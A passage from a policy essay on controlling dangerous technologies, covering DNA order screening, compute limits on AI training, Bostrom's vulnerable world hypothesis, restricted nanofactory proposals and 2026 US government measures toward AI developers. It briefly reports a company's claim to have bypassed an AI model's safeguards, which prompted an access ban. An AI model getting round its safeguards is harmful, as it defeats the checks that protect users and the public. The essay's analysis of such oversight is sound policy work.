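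| Made-to-order DNA | Companies that sell DNA or the machines that make it | The suppliers, if they screen orders and customers | Loss of US federal funding; little for private buyers | Quickly, unless somebody keeps updating the software |
| AI chips and data centres | A few makers of chips and chipmaking machines | Exporters, customs officers, electricity companies | Prison for illegal exports; modest fines for failing to disclose | Quickly, as AI training becomes more efficient |
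| Molecular nanotechnology | None known | Nobody | None specific to it | Unknown |

Fissile material is the easiest of the four to control. Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce. Advances in physics have not reduced this requirement much since the 1940s. The plants that make these materials are large and have few other uses, so a ban on unlicensed plants affects few other people. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Control could still weaken if enrichment came to need less energy or a smaller plant. Bostrom would discourage research into such methods, because he thinks slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth making bombs easier to build.

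Nobody knows how to build a molecular assembler, so nobody can say what a state would need to control to restrict molecular nanotechnology. Scientists working on possible early steps use microscopes, computers and chemicals that thousands of other laboratories also use, so restricting any of these would mostly disrupt unrelated work. The first working assemblers would be few, and states might be able to control them for a while. But if assemblers could copy themselves, anyone who obtained one could supply everybody else.

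DNA and AI chips lie between these extremes. Both have control points that governments have begun to use, and both controls need constant attention.

### Screening DNA orders

A biologist who needs a gene usually sends its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. The company screens the order by comparing it with databases of dangerous germs and toxins and checking whether the customer seems suspicious, according to *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The company then fills, delays or refuses the order. Most orders are harmless and go through.

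The US government first issued guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, as a voluntary "best practice", according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes an April 2024 framework that required recipients of federal life sciences funding to use suppliers that followed it. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 told officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days, but they took eighteen months.

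The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear and biological security non-profit, sets out its terms. Anyone who receives federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test whether the software and the suppliers catch what they should. The penalties resemble those in the July policy on gain-of-function research, with loss of federal funding for up to five years.

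As of November 2026, the United States is still phasing in DNA screening as a condition of federal funding, and the policy will apply in full from October 2027. No federal law requires every supplier to screen, and under the policy privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not.

Benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, are particularly hard to monitor because no outside company sees the order. Under the policy, any new synthesiser that a grant holder buys must block jobs that verified screening software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

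This rule does not cover older machines. Gigi Gronvall, a Johns Hopkins specialist, worries that the many synthesisers already in use could still be misused, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper. The government encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but does not require this. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening, but doubts that NIST will get enough money for all the work it must do in a short time.

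The policy may reach beyond its legal scope, because suppliers with both federal and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. But NTI points out that nothing obliges them to, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Firms that pay for it then have to compete with firms that don't. This helps explain the unusual alliance behind an open letter in June 2026 that called for mandatory screening. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, reports in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as American companies that make synthetic DNA.

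A Senate bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar would close most of the American gap. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, says the bill would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and tests that imitate an attacker. ChinaTalk describes a House bill as narrower. Neither had become law by mid-November, and NTI hopes for a combined version early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Established suppliers might shape the rules to suit themselves, a risk of regulatory capture that *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists among the challenges.

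An American screening law would not bind DNA suppliers that sell only outside the United States. About 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins expects some foreign firms to adopt American standards to keep their American customers, which could spread screening without a treaty.

How many dangerous orders screening would catch depends on whether a violator knows which suppliers screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, and a violator cannot tell suppliers apart, the chance of catching one dangerous order is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent.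 A violator who can tell them apart can order from one that does not screen, so that figure no longer applies. For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave it uncertain which suppliers might let an order through.

A 72 percent chance of detection would deter most people with a career to lose. It would be a poor defence if one missed order could lead to a pandemic, though the buyer would still need the skill to make and spread a working germ. Screening is therefore useful as one barrier among several.

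Screening software also needs maintenance. In October 2025, researchers reported a weakness in it, and Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that screening companies had written and shipped fixes before the study came out. This is encouraging, but it depended on friendly researchers finding the weakness first and on companies having the staff to fix it.

### AI chips and data centres

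AI has a narrower supply chain than biology. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. The AI Impacts essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation would need the cooperation of only a few actors because several stages of production depend on one or a few companies.

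Finding out who ends up with the chips is harder. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the terms several times. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into China in 2024. Such a wide range shows that officials can see little of what happens to chips after they are sold.

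Large data centres are easier to find because they need a big building, a large power supply and cooling equipment, and satellites can photograph them. But an outsider who sees one running cannot tell whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the operator's records or machines to find out.

There is little such access inside the United States, where nobody needs a licence to buy AI chips or train a model. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California uses the same number to decide which developers SB 53 covers.

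### How a compute limit wears away

A limit on training computation, or compute, is based on how many operations a dangerous capability is assumed to need. The number needed falls as researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with fewer operations. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, a capability that needs C operations now will need C/g^t after t years.

Three years of improvement would reduce a requirement of 10^26 operations to 3.7 × 10^24 if g is 3, or to 4.6 × 10^23 if g is 6. The difference is easier to picture in chips. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training.

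| | Operations needed | H100 chips running for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | About 32,000 |
| After three years, g = 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | About 1,200 |
| After three years, g = 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 | About 150 |

The first of these is a large industrial site that an inspector could hardly miss, but 150 chips fit in a small room. Better chips would make the installation even smaller.

Nobody knows g precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which gives a g of about 2.8. The 95 percent confidence interval was five to fourteen months, which corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 5.3. After three years, the remaining requirement would be 1.7 × 10^25 if g is 1.8 and 6.8 × 10^23 if g is 5.3, a 25-fold difference. The estimate covers only the first stage of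 training, and improvements in later stages could raise the true rate. But some gains may appear only in very large training runs, in which case small developers would benefit less than the formula implies.

A regulator can respond by lowering the limit every year so that it continues to cover the same capability, but the limit would then apply to many more people. At 10^26 operations, officials would deal with a few very rich companies, whereas at 4.6 × 10^23 they would also have to police universities and ordinary businesses, most of them doing harmless work.

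Published models erode control faster. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. This average is for general capability and may not hold for a specific dangerous skill, but it suggests that a government that restricts only closed developers would gain very little time. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) makes the underlying point about autonomous weapons, whose software is easy to copy, while the hardware for large swarms may require a big organisation.

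Efficiency gains alone do not explain such a short lag. With g at 3, four months of progress reduce the compute requirement by only about 31 percent. Developers of open models must therefore be training on a large scale themselves or learning from the closed models. If they are training on a large scale, a limit on chips would restrain them too. The limit would have to take effect before they published a model, because no government can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

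### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom considers a dangerous technology with no control point. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have removed glass and metal from circulation. They could have closed physics departments, but other scientists would have rediscovered the method, and a few of the many people able to destroy a city would have done so.

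He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it unless people take extraordinary precautions. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

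- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

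| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a devastating technology | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
| 2b | Many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
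| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that nobody intended to take | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Excluding private investors would help most with Type 1, because fewer people would have access. It would help little with Type 2a, where the dangerous actors are usually states.

Bostrom finds most of the responses he considers limited. He thinks halting all technology would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours holding back especially dangerous work while speeding up protective technologies. Making people less destructive would help little with Type 1, because one person who remained destructive might be enough to cause disaster. For biology, he suggests background checks and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everybody, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesiser. The November 2026 policy is a milder version of that idea.

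If none of this is enough, Bostrom thinks that stabilising a Type 1 vulnerability may require preventive policing based on near-total surveillance. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the wearer's hands and surroundings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the person or send the police. He calculated that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year.

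Some arithmetic shows why Bostrom considers something so extreme. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out such an attack and could not be deterred, which is over 8,000 people worldwide. If each tried once and a single success were enough for devastation, the police would have to miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000 to have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, and no ordinary police force comes near that. But if the attack needed equipment that only 10,000 people could use, there would be only about a 1 percent chance that any of them was such an attacker. A good control point can therefore replace an enormous amount of surveillance.

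Bostrom has serious reservations about the remedy. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone else. People who think they are always being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Better domestic surveillance might even worsen Type 2a dangers, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states with strong control over their own people. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not say whether the world should build such a system, only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to do so, to be weighed against other considerations.

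In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, germs or computers. He also warns that extreme cases make bad law. The lack of a trend is a good reason not to build the panopticon now. It is weaker evidence about the future, because a black ball could be a sudden discovery that earlier data would not reveal.

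Bostrom objects to waiting for clear proof because institutions take a long time to build. The superpowers knew for decades that nuclear war could destroy them, yet they managed only limited disarmament. This is a fair argument for preparing early, but a surveillance system built as a precaution could do harm even if the danger never arrived.

### Whether a lasting ban needs a police state

Proposals to stop the development of AGI raise the same worry. AI Impacts quotes two critics of a long pause. Nora Belrose feared that the global government needed to enforce one would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett thought an indefinite pause would probably require "a worldwide police state", because it would otherwise fail in the long run. They reason that research would move to countries with weaker rules and that better methods would eventually make AGI possible on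 a personal computer.

AI Impacts replies that societies have held back several technologies without a police state. American regulation made nuclear power stations so expensive that companies almost stopped building them for decades. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Because of rules on medical experiments, researchers very rarely infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. China imprisoned the scientist who made the first gene-edited babies. AI Impacts also thinks it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop one from spreading, because research depends on clusters of skilled people and capital that are difficult to rebuild elsewhere.

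These cases show that long restrictions are possible, but they are favourable examples. Countries without new nuclear power stations could burn coal and gas instead, and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged American builders. Trager observes that the bans on chemical and biological weapons were easier to agree because some powerful countries considered other weapons more effective. AGI would be far more valuable to whoever had it. AI Impacts answered in 2023 that policymakers could not tell promises of that value from the usual hype about new technologies. That answer is less convincing after a year in which private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies.

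The Soviet biological weapons programme, which AI Impacts acknowledges is a problem for its case, is the clearest warning that a police state can use its powers to hide its own violations. A government's surveillance does not help when the government itself is breaking the rule, so states need to verify each other's compliance. Trager still thinks the biological weapons ban was worth having. Scientists could not admit to working on such weapons, and only one state, Syria, had recently claimed to possess them. A ban that some governments break may still greatly reduce the number of people who do the work.

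Another reply is that today's most advanced AI systems require extraordinary numbers of specialised chips and huge amounts of electricity. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book that advocates a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI, argues from this that a ban might be no more invasive for most people than controls on nuclear weapons technology. The ban would also bind governments, so it is a form of relinquishment.

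If Anyone Builds It concedes that meaningful AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years if research on chips and methods continues. The erosion formula gives a similar date. A fast laptop performing 3 × 10^13 useful operations a second would complete about 10^21 in a year. A task that now needs 10^26 operations would come within its reach if efficiency improved 100,000-fold, which takes about ten and a half years at g = 3 and six and a half at g = 6. Nobody has measured progress over such a large range, so these dates are very rough.

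A limit on chips alone might therefore hold for several years without surveillance of ordinary people, but probably not for several decades. A longer ban would also have to slow research into more efficient methods, which is much harder to detect than a data centre because some of it needs only a few chips. AI Impacts expects this research to slow dramatically anyway during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. This is plausible because most of the funding depends on being able to sell the result. If efficiency improved by only 20% a year (g = 1.2), the same 100,000-fold improvement would take 63 years, longer than most of the historical pauses in AI Impacts' evidence, which lasted about fifty years.

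## A single programme for molecular nanotechnology

Controls on DNA and AI chips restrict things that researchers have to buy, but molecular nanotechnology has no such control point. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who founded the small American non-profit Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in 2002, proposed creating one. Under their proposal, a single authorised programme would develop the technology before anybody else, then supply the public with machines that could make only approved products.

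### How a restricted nanofactory would work

Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, described a "personal nanofactory" about the size of a microwave oven. Tiny fabricators would join molecules into blocks, and other machinery would join the blocks into larger ones until the product was complete. The fabricators would be fastened to the factory and draw their power from it, so they could not escape and multiply as in the gray goo scenario. Every order would pass through one interface, and the makers could build the restrictions into it.

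The simplest restriction would be to limit each factory to a fixed list of safe designs. But nobody could add a useful new product to the list, and someone might take the factory apart and reprogram it. Phoenix and Treder preferred to connect each factory to a central controller, which would have to approve every job. The factory would build a design only if it carried a cryptographic signature, a code that only the central library could produce.

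A design could also include conditions for its manufacture. A factory might make a surgical tool only at a doctor's request, or an untested product only for its inventor. If a factory lost its connection, it would disable itself permanently. If engineers found a flaw in one model, the controller could switch off every copy. The police would come if anyone tried to open the case.

Inventors could still design products freely from ready-made blocks about 1,000 atoms along each side, and the design software could forbid smaller blocks. Such a block holds a billion atoms and could contain a motor or a computer. It is several times smaller than a bacterium but too big to manipulate individual molecules. As long as no block contained machinery for molecular manufacturing, nobody could assemble the blocks into a new nanofactory. Software could approve most designs, leaving officials to study the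 few risky ones. Research on the factory would stay closed, but almost anyone could design products. AI companies do something similar when they let customers use a powerful model online but keep its weights private.

### Why they wanted one programme and wide distribution

Phoenix and Treder thought a second, independent project would be "far easier and far more dangerous" than the first. It would be easier because its engineers would know that the machine could work, and more dangerous because they could leave out the restrictions.

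An unrestricted factory could also copy itself. Phoenix and Treder cited Drexler's estimate that a tabletop factory could do so in an hour. At that rate, one stolen machine could become almost 17 million in a day. Even if each copy took a day to make, there would be more than a billion after thirty days. Shortages of raw materials and electricity would slow the copying, but the police would have very little time to find the first few machines.

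Phoenix and Treder were almost as worried about too much restriction, because people who could not get the benefits legally would want a black market. According to *Dealing with future nanotech dangers*, a summary on the technology news site Kurzweil Library, a report by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology warned that small nanofactories would be easy to smuggle. The center also opposed a worldwide shutdown, which it expected to drive research underground. Phoenix and Treder therefore wanted the programme to share its factories widely, so that fewer people would have a reason to build their own. The American atomic monopoly of 1946, by contrast, kept both the plants and their products in government hands.

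In Cascio's interview *Revolution in a Box*, CRN's founders said that responsible development meant preventing a monopoly by any nation, bloc or multinational company. They wanted an international administration to run the programme, though they had no detailed constitution for it. Treder thought that creating one might take as long as twenty years, according to a CRN press release.

The nanofactory administrator would have three incompatible jobs: guarding the factory's secrets, licensing inventors' designs and running a public catalogue. Phoenix (2002), in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, argued that different resources call for different codes of conduct. People who guard against loss may need to use force and deception, while the public expects merchants to be honest and librarians to be informative. An inventor whose design the administrator rejected might never learn whether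 the reason was safety or a competitor's influence.

### Rothblatt's treaty body

Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur who had helped to start satellite radio, made a more detailed proposal in a 2005 lecture. A treaty would create an organisation called IntelRep, with exclusive worldwide rights to produce self-replicating technology. Its members would have to prosecute anyone who infringed its monopoly, and let it inspect companies on their territory that worked on molecular nanotechnology.

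Every country would receive a small share in IntelRep and could buy more. Rothblatt imagined the United States holding 20 or 30 percent. To keep some competition, IntelRep would run rival laboratories in Asia, the Americas and the Europe-Africa region, and would pay for them by selling its products and offering shares to the public. Mulhall (2009), in *Cryonic Enabling Technology and the Bioweapons Risk*, stressed that IntelRep, unlike existing treaty organisations, would control intellectual property and to some degree basic research. He had seen no better proposal than Rothblatt's, but nobody had taken it up.

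Rothblatt's plan would concentrate the most dangerous work in a few visible places, which should make inspection easier. But it would bring back the private investors whom a monopoly is supposed to exclude. Rothblatt regarded the profit motive as an advantage, since it would encourage managers to take risks that officials might avoid. But because shareholders could lose only their investment, they would have the same reason to neglect the risk of a catastrophe as the owners in Shavell's model. IntelRep would develop the machines, sell them and police everyone else, much as the Atomic Energy Commission promoted the industry it regulated.

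Her model was Intelsat, the treaty organisation that ran communications satellites. By the time of her lecture, Intelsat had lost its monopoly to private competitors, and its members had privatised it in 2001. Losing the monopoly did no harm in satellite communications, but it makes Intelsat a poor precedent for a monopoly that has to last.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil supported the plan in a reply printed with it in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2006). He expected the world to need self-replicating defences against hostile replicators, because ordinary machines could not reach every outbreak in time. He also pointed out that hostile software might turn those defences against the people they protected. With such defences, IntelRep would control a worldwide weapon as well as a factory.

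### Safety without a central controller

The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group founded in 1986, began with voluntary rules, which it drafted after a February 1999 workshop that Drexler attended. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) argued that researchers should adopt their own controls before governments imposed worse ones. He cited as a precedent the NIH rules on recombinant DNA, which many privately funded laboratories had followed voluntarily.

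The guidelines also favoured safety features inside the machines. In a "broadcast architecture", a machine has no instructions of its own and must receive encrypted ones from outside. In a "vitamin architecture", it needs a substance that does not occur in nature. Either would make an accidental escape less dangerous, but a hostile builder could leave both out. Jacobstein accepted that governments would need some regulation and ways to detect misuse, but he opposed strict treaties on the basic technology because countries that obeyed them would fall behind those that did not.

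Two participants in the workshop later made a fuller case against central control. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, worried more about deliberate attacks than about accidents. They accepted that detecting a secret nanotechnology weapon might take as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. But they did not want officials to watch everyone, because they expected them to abuse the power. They preferred a system in which many automatic monitors would watch the world and each other, and reveal information to people only when it met criteria agreed in advance.

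These monitors would be part of what Drexler had called an "active shield", a network of machines that would detect an attack and respond to it. Peterson and colleagues wanted engineers to design the shield openly, so that anyone could inspect it, and they wanted countries to switch it on at the same time. They thought this was possible because engineers could probably simulate advanced nanotechnology well before they could build it.

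But detailed designs would also help an attacker. A country that built the shield first might strike before its rivals caught up, and a rival that feared this would have a reason to strike even earlier. Peterson and colleagues admitted they had "no simple answer" to this problem.

Their whole plan would depend on secure computers. They recommended software in which each program can use only the files and functions somebody has explicitly given it. Their best example was seL4, the core of an operating system, whose designers had proved mathematically that it behaves as specified. But the proof holds only if the hardware works as described. Peterson and colleagues also doubted that companies would replace their existing insecure systems.

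The completed shield would have what they called an effective monopoly of force. Although its design and ownership would be decentralised, it would have at least as much power to stop people as the central administrator they feared. The choice between the plans depends on whether an institution or a network of machines is more likely to go wrong, and whether people could correct it afterwards. CRN's proposal seems better on the second point, because people can dismiss an administrator more easily than they can switch off a shield designed to resist interference.

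### Three conditions for a single programme

The CRN plan would work only if the programme finished early enough to test its restrictions and distribute its nanofactories before a rival built one without restrictions. The American lead with the atomic bomb lasted only four years, and Phoenix and Treder expected a second nanotechnology project to be much easier than the first. Once ordinary people owned nanofactories, every government would also know that such machines were possible.

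Sharing would remove only some of the reasons to compete. A family that could make cheap clothes and computers at home might have little use for an unrestricted factory, but an army that wanted weapons would still need one. If the administrator approved advanced weapons for some governments, others would want their own programme. If it refused every government, the strongest military powers might never join.

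The restrictions would also have to survive every attempt to remove them. Suppose there were a billion factories, and each had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of someone breaking its controls in a given year. The chance of at least one breach that year would be 63 percent, and one unrestricted factory could make others.

Phoenix and Treder believed that the controls could be "virtually unbreakable", and compared them with smart cards and systems that stop people from copying films. But programmers had already broken DVD encryption in 1999, and their method spread online. A nanofactory in constant contact with its controller would be safer than a DVD player, because the controller could shut it down. But that connection would also make the controller a target. Anyone who stole the library's signing key could make a weapon design look approved to every factory in the world.

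Finally, the public would have to trust the administrator, which could stop any household or country from manufacturing. *Small Machines, Big Choices*, by Treder and Phoenix, lists oppressive world government among the dangers of molecular manufacturing. Locks and signatures could restrain the users of their factories, but Treder and Phoenix did not explain how to keep the people who approved the designs in check.

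### The argument over whether it could work

While CRN was planning for nanofactories, Richard Smalley argued that nobody could build them. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Texas, had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he objected that an assembler would have to control every atom around the site of a reaction. Each atom would need its own manipulator, and so many "fat fingers" would not fit. The fingers would also be sticky, since an atom might bond to the manipulator and not come off.

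Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules in position, as enzymes do in living cells, and ordinary chemical forces would make them react. The two men exchanged letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry but pointed out that they work in water, which limits what they can make. He asked what chemistry Drexler would use instead. Drexler referred to his calculations for dry machinery, but Smalley was not persuaded. He accused Drexler of frightening children with stories of self-copying robots.

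Drexler had the better answer on fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's question about chemistry was harder to answer without an experiment. In 2003, a Japanese team used a microscope's tip to pull a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back, so sticking does not always prevent a tool from placing an atom. But a machine that placed one carbon atom a second would need more than a million billion years to make a gram. A nanofactory would need enormous numbers of fabricators working quickly with very few errors, and nobody has shown how to build even a small group of them.

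The American government spent about $20.9 billion on nanotechnology between the 2001 and 2015 fiscal years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, but mostly on the wider field rather than on assemblers. Research on risks also focused mostly on the wider field. *A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Academies review of the programme, reported $38.5 million for research on health, safety and the environment, such as tests of whether nanoparticles are toxic. The review also considered manufacturing by placing molecules. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient this might become, and recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

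Little money followed. Open Philanthropy, an American grant maker, later found little explicit academic work on the technology and no consensus on whether it was feasible. The Biden administration asked for about $2.2 billion for nanotechnology in the 2025 fiscal year, but the budget still covered the wider field.

As of late 2026, nobody has publicly shown an assembler or a nanofactory. Scientists can fold DNA into chosen shapes, design new proteins and move single atoms on a surface. A few groups still pursue Drexler's aim directly, including CBN Nano Technologies, a private company in Ottawa that holds patents on building structures by positioning molecules. Scepticism has held the field back more than any safety rule, and one convincing experiment could quickly remove that protection.

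### Rules for a machine that does not exist

Treder (2006) argued for acting early because institutions take longer to build than technologies, and warned that policy made at the last minute would probably fail and might make matters worse. Collingridge reasoned the same way, and nanotechnology should be a favourable case for this reasoning, since no large industry stands in the way.

The forecasts behind his urgency have done badly so far. In Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Phoenix had "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and thought it might take only ten years. The ten years passed without it, and the three decades end in 2033. Mulhall wrote in 2009 that a self-replicator was "very close now". A government that had created the administration in 2003 would have run it for more than two decades with no molecular manufacturing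 to control, and might have closed it by now.

Early rules can also address the wrong danger. The Foresight guidelines of 2000 concentrated on machines that could copy themselves in the wild, although according to Lewis (2009), a writer on nanotechnology, people in the field had recognised early on that this issue was a distraction. He contrasted self-replicating nanotechnology with recombinant DNA, which already existed when scientists discussed its safety in 1975. He thought nobody doing basic research on nanotechnology was waiting for rules on escaped replicators.

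Restricting the early steps would have stopped useful work. In 1981, Drexler proposed protein design as a route to molecular machines. Biologists have since learned to design proteins for medicine, and in 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built on a designed protein particle. If officials had closed protein research to private investors in the 1980s to prevent nanofactories, they might have delayed such medicines without preventing any known danger. The ban on federal funding for mirror organisms is easier to justify because biologists can at least name the main steps towards making one.

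Preparing for advanced nanotechnology would be much less burdensome than restricting research into it. Peterson and colleagues thought the technology was decades away and less urgent than biological or computer attacks, but they still recommended an early assessment of its risks. Governments could also agree in advance which experimental result would trigger inspections or a joint programme. A sensible trigger might be a machine that builds working copies of its own main parts by positioning molecules. This agreement would not restrict present research, but it would work only if the first laboratory to build such a machine published the result or let inspectors see it.

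## Government control of AI developers, from early access to a single state project

AI developers already have customers, data centres and shareholders, so a government that wants control of them has to take it or bargain for it. Nobody makes nanofactories yet, so a government could write rules for them without disturbing an industry. In 2026 the American government took some control of AI developers and bargained for some. It did not take over any of the leading developers, though several politicians and writers argued that it should own part or all of them.

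A government can have four kinds of power over an AI developer. It can find out what the developer is building, stop a training run or a release, own shares in the company, or order it to do particular work. Having one of these powers does not guarantee the others.

### What the American government gained in 2026

| Date | Measure | What the government gained |
|---|---|---|
| February and March | The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act and labelled it a supply chain risk | A way to punish refusal, but not command |
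| 2 June | An executive order invited developers to submit models before release | Sight, if the developer agrees |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models | A veto that lasted about two and a half weeks |
| 29 September | Six companies signed a safety accord | A promise of outside audits |
| 15 October | The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter | Reports of incidents, if developers comply |
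| 5 November | The Justice Department announced its own task force | Closer coordination of prosecutions |

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who decides how the military may use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's involvement. According to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the Pentagon threatened in February to invoke the Defense Production Act to change those terms, and later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets a president put government orders ahead of private ones. Presidents have mostly used it for physical goods such as steel, ships and medical supplies, and it was unclear how it could apply to a software company's conditions of use.

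The designation warns military contractors away from a supplier. It could cost Anthropic business, but it could not give the Pentagon the model it wanted. The military was also too small a customer to dictate terms. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) put American defence spending on autonomous systems and AI at $13.5 billion, to be divided among many suppliers. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's sales alone had reached a rate of almost $47 billion a year by May.

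The June executive order asks developers to let the government examine advanced models for 30 days before releasing them, but developers may decline. According to Lichtenberg, Trump had earlier backed out of signing a reportedly stronger order. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, said in October that new generations of models were arriving within weeks of each other. At that pace, a month's review is a long delay, and a developer worried about its rivals has good reason to decline.

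Ten days after the order, the government compelled Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June. The account in Johnson's *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Mythos* comes from a personal blog, so its details need some caution. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter barring all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. The reported reason was another company's claim that it had bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone until the department lifted the ban.

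This was the only measure in the table that took a product off the market. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which explains how a department that polices shipments could restrict an online service. But the ban, as Johnson describes it, restricted access to finished models, but not training. It also came three days after the release, so anyone who wanted to misuse the models had already had time to try.

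The accord of 29 September is 308 words long. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking in unintended ways. Robinson called the accord "no substitute for hard law". Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that administration officials and the signatories set on 3 December. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are to hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

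These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. But the accord gives the government no power to punish a company that misses them, and the companies will hire their own auditors. An auditor who wants to keep a client has some reason to be lenient, unless the government or the public can read the report.

### The Super Intelligence Force

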